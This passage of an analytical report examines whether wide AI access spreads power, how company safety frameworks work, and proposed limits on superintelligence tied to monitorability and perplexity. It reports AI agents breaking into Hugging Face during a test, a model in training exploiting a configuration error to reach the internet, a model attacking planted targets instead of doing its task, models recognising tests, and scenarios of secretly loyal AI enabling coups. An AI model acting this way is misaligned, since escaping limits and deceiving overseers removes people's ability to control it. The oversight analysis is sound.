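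This is a prediction about cause and effect, so it could be wrong even if OpenAI keeps its promises about access. Altman's two futures could also both happen, since everyone could use a superintelligence that a few companies own.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies used the word "democratisation" for four aims. Democratising use means making AI easy for many people to use. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build it, for example by sharing models or computing power. Democratising profits means distributing the money AI companies make. Democratising governance means giving the people affected a say in how companies build, release and use AI.

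Researchers are often just as vague. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75% of the papers it examined on democratisation gave no goal for it, and 59% did not explain how it would come about. The stated goals were mainly wider access and use.

Each of the four can happen without the others. For example, an AI tool for discovering drugs can also find new toxins, and few people would benefit directly from using it. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few approved users could run the tool and everyone could have the medicines, which would spread the benefits without spreading use. They also discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which a company would bind itself to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceeded, say, 1% of the world's economic output. This could pay people who had never used the company's products, but it would give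 them no influence over what the company built.

Seger and colleagues argue that governance takes precedence, because the other three are good only if the people affected want them. A public might vote to restrict a dangerous model, as many countries restrict certain medicines, and a company that then released the model to everyone would be overriding a democratic decision. This argument is persuasive within a democracy but harder to apply to a product that affects the whole world, because American voters could choose to keep a model from foreigners who had no say.

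In June 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki wrote that many people, companies, communities and countries should be able to "build, benefit, and hold power". But OpenAI mostly offers the public the use of its products, so its prediction that wide access will spread power depends on how much power people get from using them.

### Many users, few owners

A company that provides AI to the public sets the price and decides which requests the model refuses. It also chooses what the model does when the user expresses no preference, and it can withdraw the service.

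Wide access to AI agents could make thousands of firms more capable while giving their shared provider power over all of them. Suppose a small accountancy firm replaces half its staff with one provider's agents and gets much more done. If the provider doubles the price, the firm has to pay, find another provider or hire people again. If the provider changes a default so that the agents favour its own payment service, the firm may not notice. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how suddenly customers can lose a model through no fault of their own.

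Users are better protected if they can switch to a similar service. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* criticises Altman for not presenting competition among providers as an alternative to concentrated power. It argues that his logic lets OpenAI stay at the centre while calling itself a force for decentralisation.

OpenAI partly answered this in its November essay. It wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that OpenAI wants many companies to succeed instead of one winning a race. However, hundreds of successful companies could all rent models from the same two or three developers. OpenAI does not say how many independent developers would be enough, or what it would do if it pulled far ahead of the rest.

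High costs may limit how many organisations can run advanced AI systems. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post by an AI safety researcher on the blog Windows on Theory, compares AI with the large, expensive computers of the 1960s. Hobbyists who wanted to decentralise computing succeeded because computers became small and cheap. AI systems are instead moving into ever larger data centres, and the author worries that the few organisations able to afford them could capture all the economic value AI creates.

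Downloadable models limit this power, because a provider cannot charge much for something that customers can run themselves. But those models trail the leading models by several months, so the limit is weakest for the newest capabilities. Competition also protects only customers, so it does little for someone who has lost their job and cannot pay any provider.

### When nobody needs your work

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that governments and companies treat ordinary people well mainly because people make money for them and can threaten their power by voting, changing jobs or rebelling. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the government loses that reason to invest in people, and people lose the bargaining power their work gave them.

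A personal AI might not restore this bargaining power, because an employer who can run the same model directly has no reason to pay someone to pass on its answers.

In the book's history of metalworking, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons. Cheap iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and power became less centralised. OpenAI hopes cheap AI will have a similar effect. But iron weapons gave ordinary people power partly because rulers needed people to carry them, and rulers may not need people to operate AI agents.

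The book's main comparison is with countries that live on oil or other natural resources. Their governments can get rich without a productive population, and many neglect their people. But the comparison also shows that neglect is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway did much better than either and has saved more than $300,000 per person in its oil fund.

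Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. If AI follows the same pattern, countries with strong institutions have a good chance of sharing the wealth. But the book argues that few countries are like Norway, that AI will not run out as oil does, and that surveillance and armed drones could let a government ignore threats of revolt. The last point is the most worrying, because people could then lose their political bargaining power soon after their economic bargaining power.

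The argument also depends on AI and robots replacing almost all human work. If essential jobs still need people, the people doing them can make demands, although the unemployed may not be able to. Altman and Pachocki say that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. But OpenAI does not control how much its customers automate, and those customers have a strong incentive to cut costs.

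### Institutions that run without people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the concern from wages to institutions. Governments, businesses and the media need workers, officials, soldiers and audiences, and this need helps keep them responsive to what people want. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, people could lose influence over all these institutions even without a sudden leap in technology or an attack by hostile AI.

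For example, a tax office might first automate simple decisions, then appeals, then the drafting of new rules. Each step might save money and reduce errors, but eventually there might be no official left who understood the system well enough to correct it or who could refuse an unjust order. Delegation could also hurt the owners of AI, since competition might force them to hand over decisions they would rather keep.

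Wide access does not prevent people from collectively losing control to AI, and might speed up that loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of the process, in which capable AI leads to widespread use, which then pushes people out of paid work. If everyone hands more decisions to an AI agent, each person may save time while people as a group lose control.

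A gradual process leaves a country time to respond, for example by requiring human judges, human officials and elections in which only people vote. Windows on Theory rightly argues that people and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against individual autonomy, and that the economy ultimately depends on what humans value. But the choice may put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals automate faster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stays unreliable in unusual cases, institutions will still need people. The case made by Kulveit and colleagues so far rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurements of lost influence, and they themselves call for more research and data collection.

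### A few people with a better model

A small group could also use advanced AI to seize power quickly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one leader. It could also give a few people exclusive access to superhuman skill in strategy, weapons design and hacking.

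The third danger the report describes is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might replace staff with obedient AI systems and order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation could pass it on to later ones, including military systems that seemed safe in tests. A plotter would not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

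Public access to AI would offer little protection if insiders had something much stronger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next system before anyone else. The public might still have an excellent model, but it would be weaker and have more safeguards. A company could also run far more copies of its system than anyone could with a personal subscription. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

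A coup of this kind would need AI far more capable than today's. Governments or armed forces would also have to be using the loyal or secretly loyal systems, and their testers might discover the loyalty. If several developers had similar models, each could help governments examine the others' systems. A lead of a few months might be too short for anyone to seize a country, unless AI was by then speeding up AI research so much that the lead kept growing. Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher with a single leading developer, but still serious with several.

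Forethought recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier. Sharing makes exclusive control harder, which supports part of OpenAI's case. But giving strong AI to a parliament, a court and a rival developer could probably do more to stop a coup than giving ordinary chatbots to a billion people.

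### Would restrictions concentrate power faster?

Supporters of wide access can accept these dangers and reply that restrictions would concentrate power sooner and more surely. Mass replacement of workers is a forecast, whereas if a government let only itself and a few companies use the strongest AI, their exclusive access would begin immediately. Ordinary people would then have weaker tools for dealing with the same powerful institutions.

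Windows on Theory adds that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. It says that there were many Soviet spies in America in the McCarthy period, but that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. It also warns that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports this concern, arguing that a country or company with a temporary lead could make its dominance permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its own favour.

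This is a strong argument against reserving general-purpose AI for a few organisations, but a much weaker one against narrower rules. People lose little power when a chatbot refuses to help design a virus. A cap on the capability of all models, including those that developers use only internally, could narrow the gap between insiders and the public. Rules are most likely to concentrate power when they restrict the public but leave the company or government free to use the same capability.

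The reply also shows only that withholding AI can be harmful. Wide access may well be necessary to disperse power and still be far from enough, because it doesn't change who owns AI or who makes the decisions.

### What happened when companies asked the public

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI called for public oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Its leaders admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it, according to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*. The same month, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways to set rules for AI, and said that the first experiments were not meant to bind the company.

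For its "collective alignment" project in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries how models should respond to difficult requests. OpenAI then revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, but it kept the final decision and did not adopt every change that participants favoured.

Anthropic's best-known experiment went further by training a model on rules the public had helped to write. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but the company's data did not let them balance it by race. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data.

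Participants submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they judged irrelevant, which left 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups, putting people with similar opinions together. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed.

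The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a rule, about three-quarters of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.38 and fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process promising but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection because a large minority can block a rule, but a minority too small to form its own group cannot.

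Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, the list of principles used in training. One model used the public's principles and the other used Anthropic's, and the two lists shared about half their ideas. The models scored almost the same on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

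The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined more often to give subjective opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. So a model that mirrors public opinion may not be the one the public wants.

The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but it gave the public much less power than the word "constitution" suggests. The researchers wrote the 21 opening statements, set the cut-off and turned the results into training instructions. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants had no vote on prices, release dates or how fast Anthropic should develop stronger models. In its 2024 documentation for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adopting one principle from the exercise, about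 accessibility for people with disabilities. The public therefore influenced a commercial product, but Anthropic chose the principle and had no duty to adopt any.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls such experiments initial steps and proposes a series of levels for measuring progress towards democratic control. Seger and colleagues suggest giving difficult decisions to a group of people chosen by lottery, who would have time to question experts. To share power in this way, a company would have to commit in advance to accepting the group's decision, even an expensive one. It would also have to decide which countries' citizens were eligible, since a panel of Americans cannot represent users in India.

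### What evidence would settle it?

We would learn little from growth in the number of users, because both OpenAI and its critics expect it. The observations in the table would be more useful.

| What to observe | Evidence that access spreads power | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of provider | Customers switch easily after a price rise or a ban | Customers have no comparable model to move to |
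| Public and internal models | The public soon gets models about as capable as those insiders use | Insiders' lead grows |
| Disputes with stronger opponents | People with AI win more often against firms and governments | The side with more computing power usually wins |
| Government income | Most tax still comes from people's work and spending | Most comes from AI companies, and spending on people falls |
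| Public decisions | Companies carry out decisions that cost them money | Companies choose which results to follow |

According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes in 2022 provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the corporate tax share rose towards those levels, governments would depend less on people's work. Norway's example shows that this can happen without people receiving less or losing influence, so the rise would count against OpenAI only if one of those also happened. Insiders' lead over the public is harder to track, because outsiders can compare public and internal models only if companies disclose the models they use themselves.

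## What safeguards do companies require of themselves?

Outsiders know little about the models companies use only internally, so much depends on the rules companies set for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve AI companies had published one by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

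The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's document influenced how it chooses which dangers to track. OpenAI's framework is the best example of how such rules work in practice, because in 2026 the company had to apply the framework's strictest level to a real model.

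### From a danger to a decision

OpenAI first decides which capabilities to track. It tracks a capability only if it can measure it and the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable, and one that nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021. OpenAI currently tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses political persuasion through its usage rules because persuasion does not meet these criteria.

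OpenAI defines two capability thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do all the engineering itself when connected to laboratory equipment. For self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

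The company then tests the model to estimate what it could do if it never refused, because attackers may find a way around refusals. It sets a warning score for each automated test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the counting of refusals can affect the result. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with a warning score of 80%. Astra got 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. With this cautious method, Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, and OpenAI treated it as High.

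Tests for the Critical level are less settled. OpenAI has just replaced two of its three biology tests for this level with three new ones. It dropped one of the old tests partly because unfinished versions of its models had inferred from a label in the software that each question had exactly one right answer. OpenAI says choosing a warning score for the new tests is difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below the warning scores on both the old and new tests, so the change did not affect the result. But a company that chooses the tests, sets the scores and interprets the results has a lot of influence over when its own rules apply.

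If a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which do harm on their own. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue, for instance, that the model consistently follows instructions or that it can't reach anything it could damage.

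OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he names, decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for their advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The table sets these rules beside what Stelling and colleagues found across the industry.

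| | OpenAI's framework | Stelling and colleagues on all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Mostly familiar categories, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, defined by what a model can do | Often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure |
| Internal use | Safeguards required at Critical for every danger; at High, for large-scale internal use of models with strong hacking skills | California law requires large developers to cover it |
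| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he names; the board can reverse the decision | Often unclear who has the final say or a veto |
| Outside review | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | Largely absent; seven companies score zero even on internal audit |
| A rival's conduct | Can justify weaker safeguards, on three conditions | Several companies measure their own risk relative to competitors |

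The conditions in the last row apply when OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the other developer. This is sensible up to a point, since a strict filter on one model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But it ties everyone's standard to that of the least careful company. If each developer stays only slightly more protective than the next, they can all end up far below where they started without breaking their own rules.

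### What happened when Astra reached the top level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal.

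In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it discovered two further flaws and used them in an attack. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it released the model with restrictions on its most advanced hacking skills.

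| What the framework set out for the Critical level | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got there | On 18 August, it still described the revision as future work |
| A halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | A pause for Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, while other Astra work continued |
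| Safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release | Isolated test environments, encryption of the model, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's own judgement, on 1 September, that its safeguards did so |

OpenAI's safeguards use substantial computing power and can delay its work. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns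 from rewards for good results.

None of these measures was a general halt. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August, some Astra training and testing was running under the new controls, and a significant number of other tasks were still on hold until they met them.

OpenAI could reply that the halt never applied. Until 1 September it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the framework calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution" with models that might reach that level. By the time OpenAI confirmed the level, it believed its safeguards were good enough. That reading fits the framework's wording, but it means the rule barely constrains the company, because the company decides when a model is officially Critical and when the safeguards are sufficient.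 Outsiders can check such a decision only against a standard for Critical that the company wrote down beforehand.

A complete halt might also have been a mistake, because it would have stopped the safety and alignment work that OpenAI moved into its new secure environments first. That work seems to have been useful. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and planted targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, partly because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

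The late revision is harder to defend. OpenAI had known since April 2025 that its framework contained no worked-out standard for Critical models, and had expected to update the document before needing one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023. At the end of September, when Astra was already on sale, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework for this.

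The thresholds also failed to catch the year's most serious incident, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so those agents did not have that designation. Below the Critical level, the framework focuses on release and large-scale internal use, but the agents were taking a test. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

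In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, so the incident had a greater effect than the Critical designation. OpenAI's broadest pauses so far have followed incidents, although the framework is supposed to make the company stop before they happen.

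OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a stricter process in which a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access. But OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open how often the group will be involved.

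### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, along with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

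Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on each criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept. A company might, for example, accept at most a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Without such a figure, "sufficiently minimize" has no fixed meaning, and an outsider can't tell from the published framework whether Astra's 91.5% refusal rate against jailbreaks is enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch considers the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but objects that it generally gives no level of assurance for its safeguards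 and so "isn't much of a commitment".

The researchers also found that most companies qualify important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". This wording lets a company keep its word whether or not it pauses. Most companies also scored close to zero on plans for discovering dangers not yet identified. For loss of control, they tended to describe research they would like to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

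The percentages measure the frameworks against an ideal that the researchers took from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Someone with a different ideal would choose other criteria and weights, and a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic is a third of the way to being safe. The grades also apply to the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and dropped a pledge to pause. The researchers found that other companies had also weakened commitments when they revised their frameworks, often without listing the changes or justifying them, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has learned something or just lowered its standards.

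The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader than the study by Stelling and colleagues, which examines the frameworks in more depth. The index had 33 indicators across six areas when they compared the two. Its breadth makes it more useful for comparing companies as a whole, but less useful for finding the sentence in a policy that a company should change. The institute campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, which could affect how it weighs the indicators, so the individual indicators are more informative than the overall grade.

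### Does immature science excuse vague rules?

The companies defend flexible wording on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks precisely. OpenAI says it aspires to full safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. But it thinks such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic given this uncertainty.

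Companies have good reason to avoid binding themselves to exact thresholds. Nobody knows how a score on a virology test translates into the chance of an epidemic. A company that committed to an exact cutoff score in 2023 might now be stopping harmless models, or releasing dangerous ones that scored just below it. OpenAI's discarded biology tests show how quickly a precise measurement can stop being a good one.

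But immature science seems to explain only some of the vagueness. On analysing and evaluating risk, the median company scored 17%, and the best practices in the industry combined scored only 28%, as one would expect if every company were struggling with the same scientific problem. On governance, the median was 20%, but the best practices combined scored 75%. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to hire an auditor, publish a list of changes or name the person who can veto a release. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position.

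A company that can't commit to a number can also commit to a procedure. OpenAI already does this with its agents. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't tell within 30 minutes whether a serious alarm is false. OpenAI could set a similar rule for thresholds, under which training would stop if it could not rule out a Critical capability within a week, and would resume only when an outside reviewer agreed. Its framework set no deadline for Astra, and the company took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a designation.

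The law gives companies a further reason to be vague, since a company that makes fewer definite promises has fewer to break. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. It depends on legal thresholds for computing power and may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. The two documents together describe OpenAI's practices, so there may be argument over which of their promises a regulator can enforce.

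### What companies do with their rules

A score based on a company's written policy can understate or overstate its safeguards in practice. OpenAI's monitoring in August went well beyond what its framework describes, so such a score would have missed it. Other companies may have good policies and ignore them. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, and they also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how well it would work.

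Safeguards also need staff to carry them out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. If these allegations are even partly true, OpenAI's staff would have known of many problems that a reader of its framework could not have discovered.

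Outside assessors with access to a company's systems can learn more. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

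The terms give the assessors some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

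Time may matter as much as access for outside testers. Before Astra's release, the British government's AI Security Institute tested how easily people could monitor the model, but it had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model worked as an agent. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card and released the model anyway. OpenAI's framework calls for outside testing only when the company thinks a release warrants it and testers are available, and it doesn't require the company to wait for them to finish.

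## How would a limit on superintelligence work?

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes, as a first step, that no frontier developer should go beyond a certain level of capability until people can monitor its models well enough. However, OpenAI had earlier released Astra before outsiders finished testing how easily people could monitor it.

Under the essay's two principles, developers should keep to limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Companies already attempt the second separately in their safety frameworks, and the essay would extend it to the whole industry. The limits on intelligence go further, because they would apply even to an AI that did exactly what its developers intended. OpenAI's reason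 for them is that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

Suppose a government consults an AI about its budget, and for years the AI has been right for reasons that no official can follow. The officials could still reject its advice, but they would have no basis for it and would probably stop trying. Keeping the AI close enough to human ability for people to check its work might solve this problem, while better alignment would not.

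OpenAI's position has become stricter over the past year. In November 2025 it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). In September 2026 Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should not even train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). The Hugging Face break-in is a good reason to apply such a condition before release.

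The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and "as human capabilities grow". The second condition is ambiguous because people are becoming more capable largely by using AI, and OpenAI does not say whether capabilities that depend on AI count. If they do, each new model could help justify a higher limit for the next one. If they don't, this condition would hardly raise the limit for decades. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot.

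### Why monitoring comes first

Monitorability is how well people can observe and understand what a model is doing and why. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out while it solves a problem. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out.

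A monitoring test has an advantage over a general promise of safety, since evaluators can measure how often a developer's staff and tools notice problems the evaluators already know about. But a developer can test only the models it already has, so its evidence before crossing a threshold comes from weaker models, which OpenAI says are easier to monitor. A good standard would therefore have to require a margin of safety, or make the developer stop just past the threshold and run the test again.

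### Turning prediction into a score

The thresholds also need a measure of capability. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. It calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Pachocki had made the case for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He divides the making of a modern AI into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text, and later work that draws out the abilities it has acquired. He believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so anyone who wants warning of them should track how well models predict. Other tests are also useful only for a limited range of models. The benchmarks of GPT-2's day had become too easy by about GPT-4, and it would make little sense to give GPT-2 most of today's.

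To calculate the score, a developer takes some text that it kept out of training and splits it into tokens. For each token, the model sees the preceding text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The developer records p, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

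perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct token on three occasions, the values of −log p are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.07, so the perplexity is about 2.9. This is equivalent, on average, to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

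Pachocki reports log-perplexities. The table converts them to perplexity on the assumption that he uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
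| A model used on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | "Groundbreaking" results |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The differences look small, but they accumulate over a passage. A model that scores 0.70 gives a typical 100-token passage about 22,000 times the probability that a model scoring 0.80 does.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses them. He also wants a first common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading models' written reasoning.

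Pachocki considers this urgent because AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and once it upgraded to the model at about 0.76, important results began to arrive one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but limited, because a new training method, unlike a proof, usually has to hold up in expensive experiments. Pachocki acknowledges that pretraining research relies more on experiments, but replies that researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

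### One model, two scores

A shared limit needs a score that is comparable across companies. Log-perplexity per token is not, because companies use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, and a model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step.

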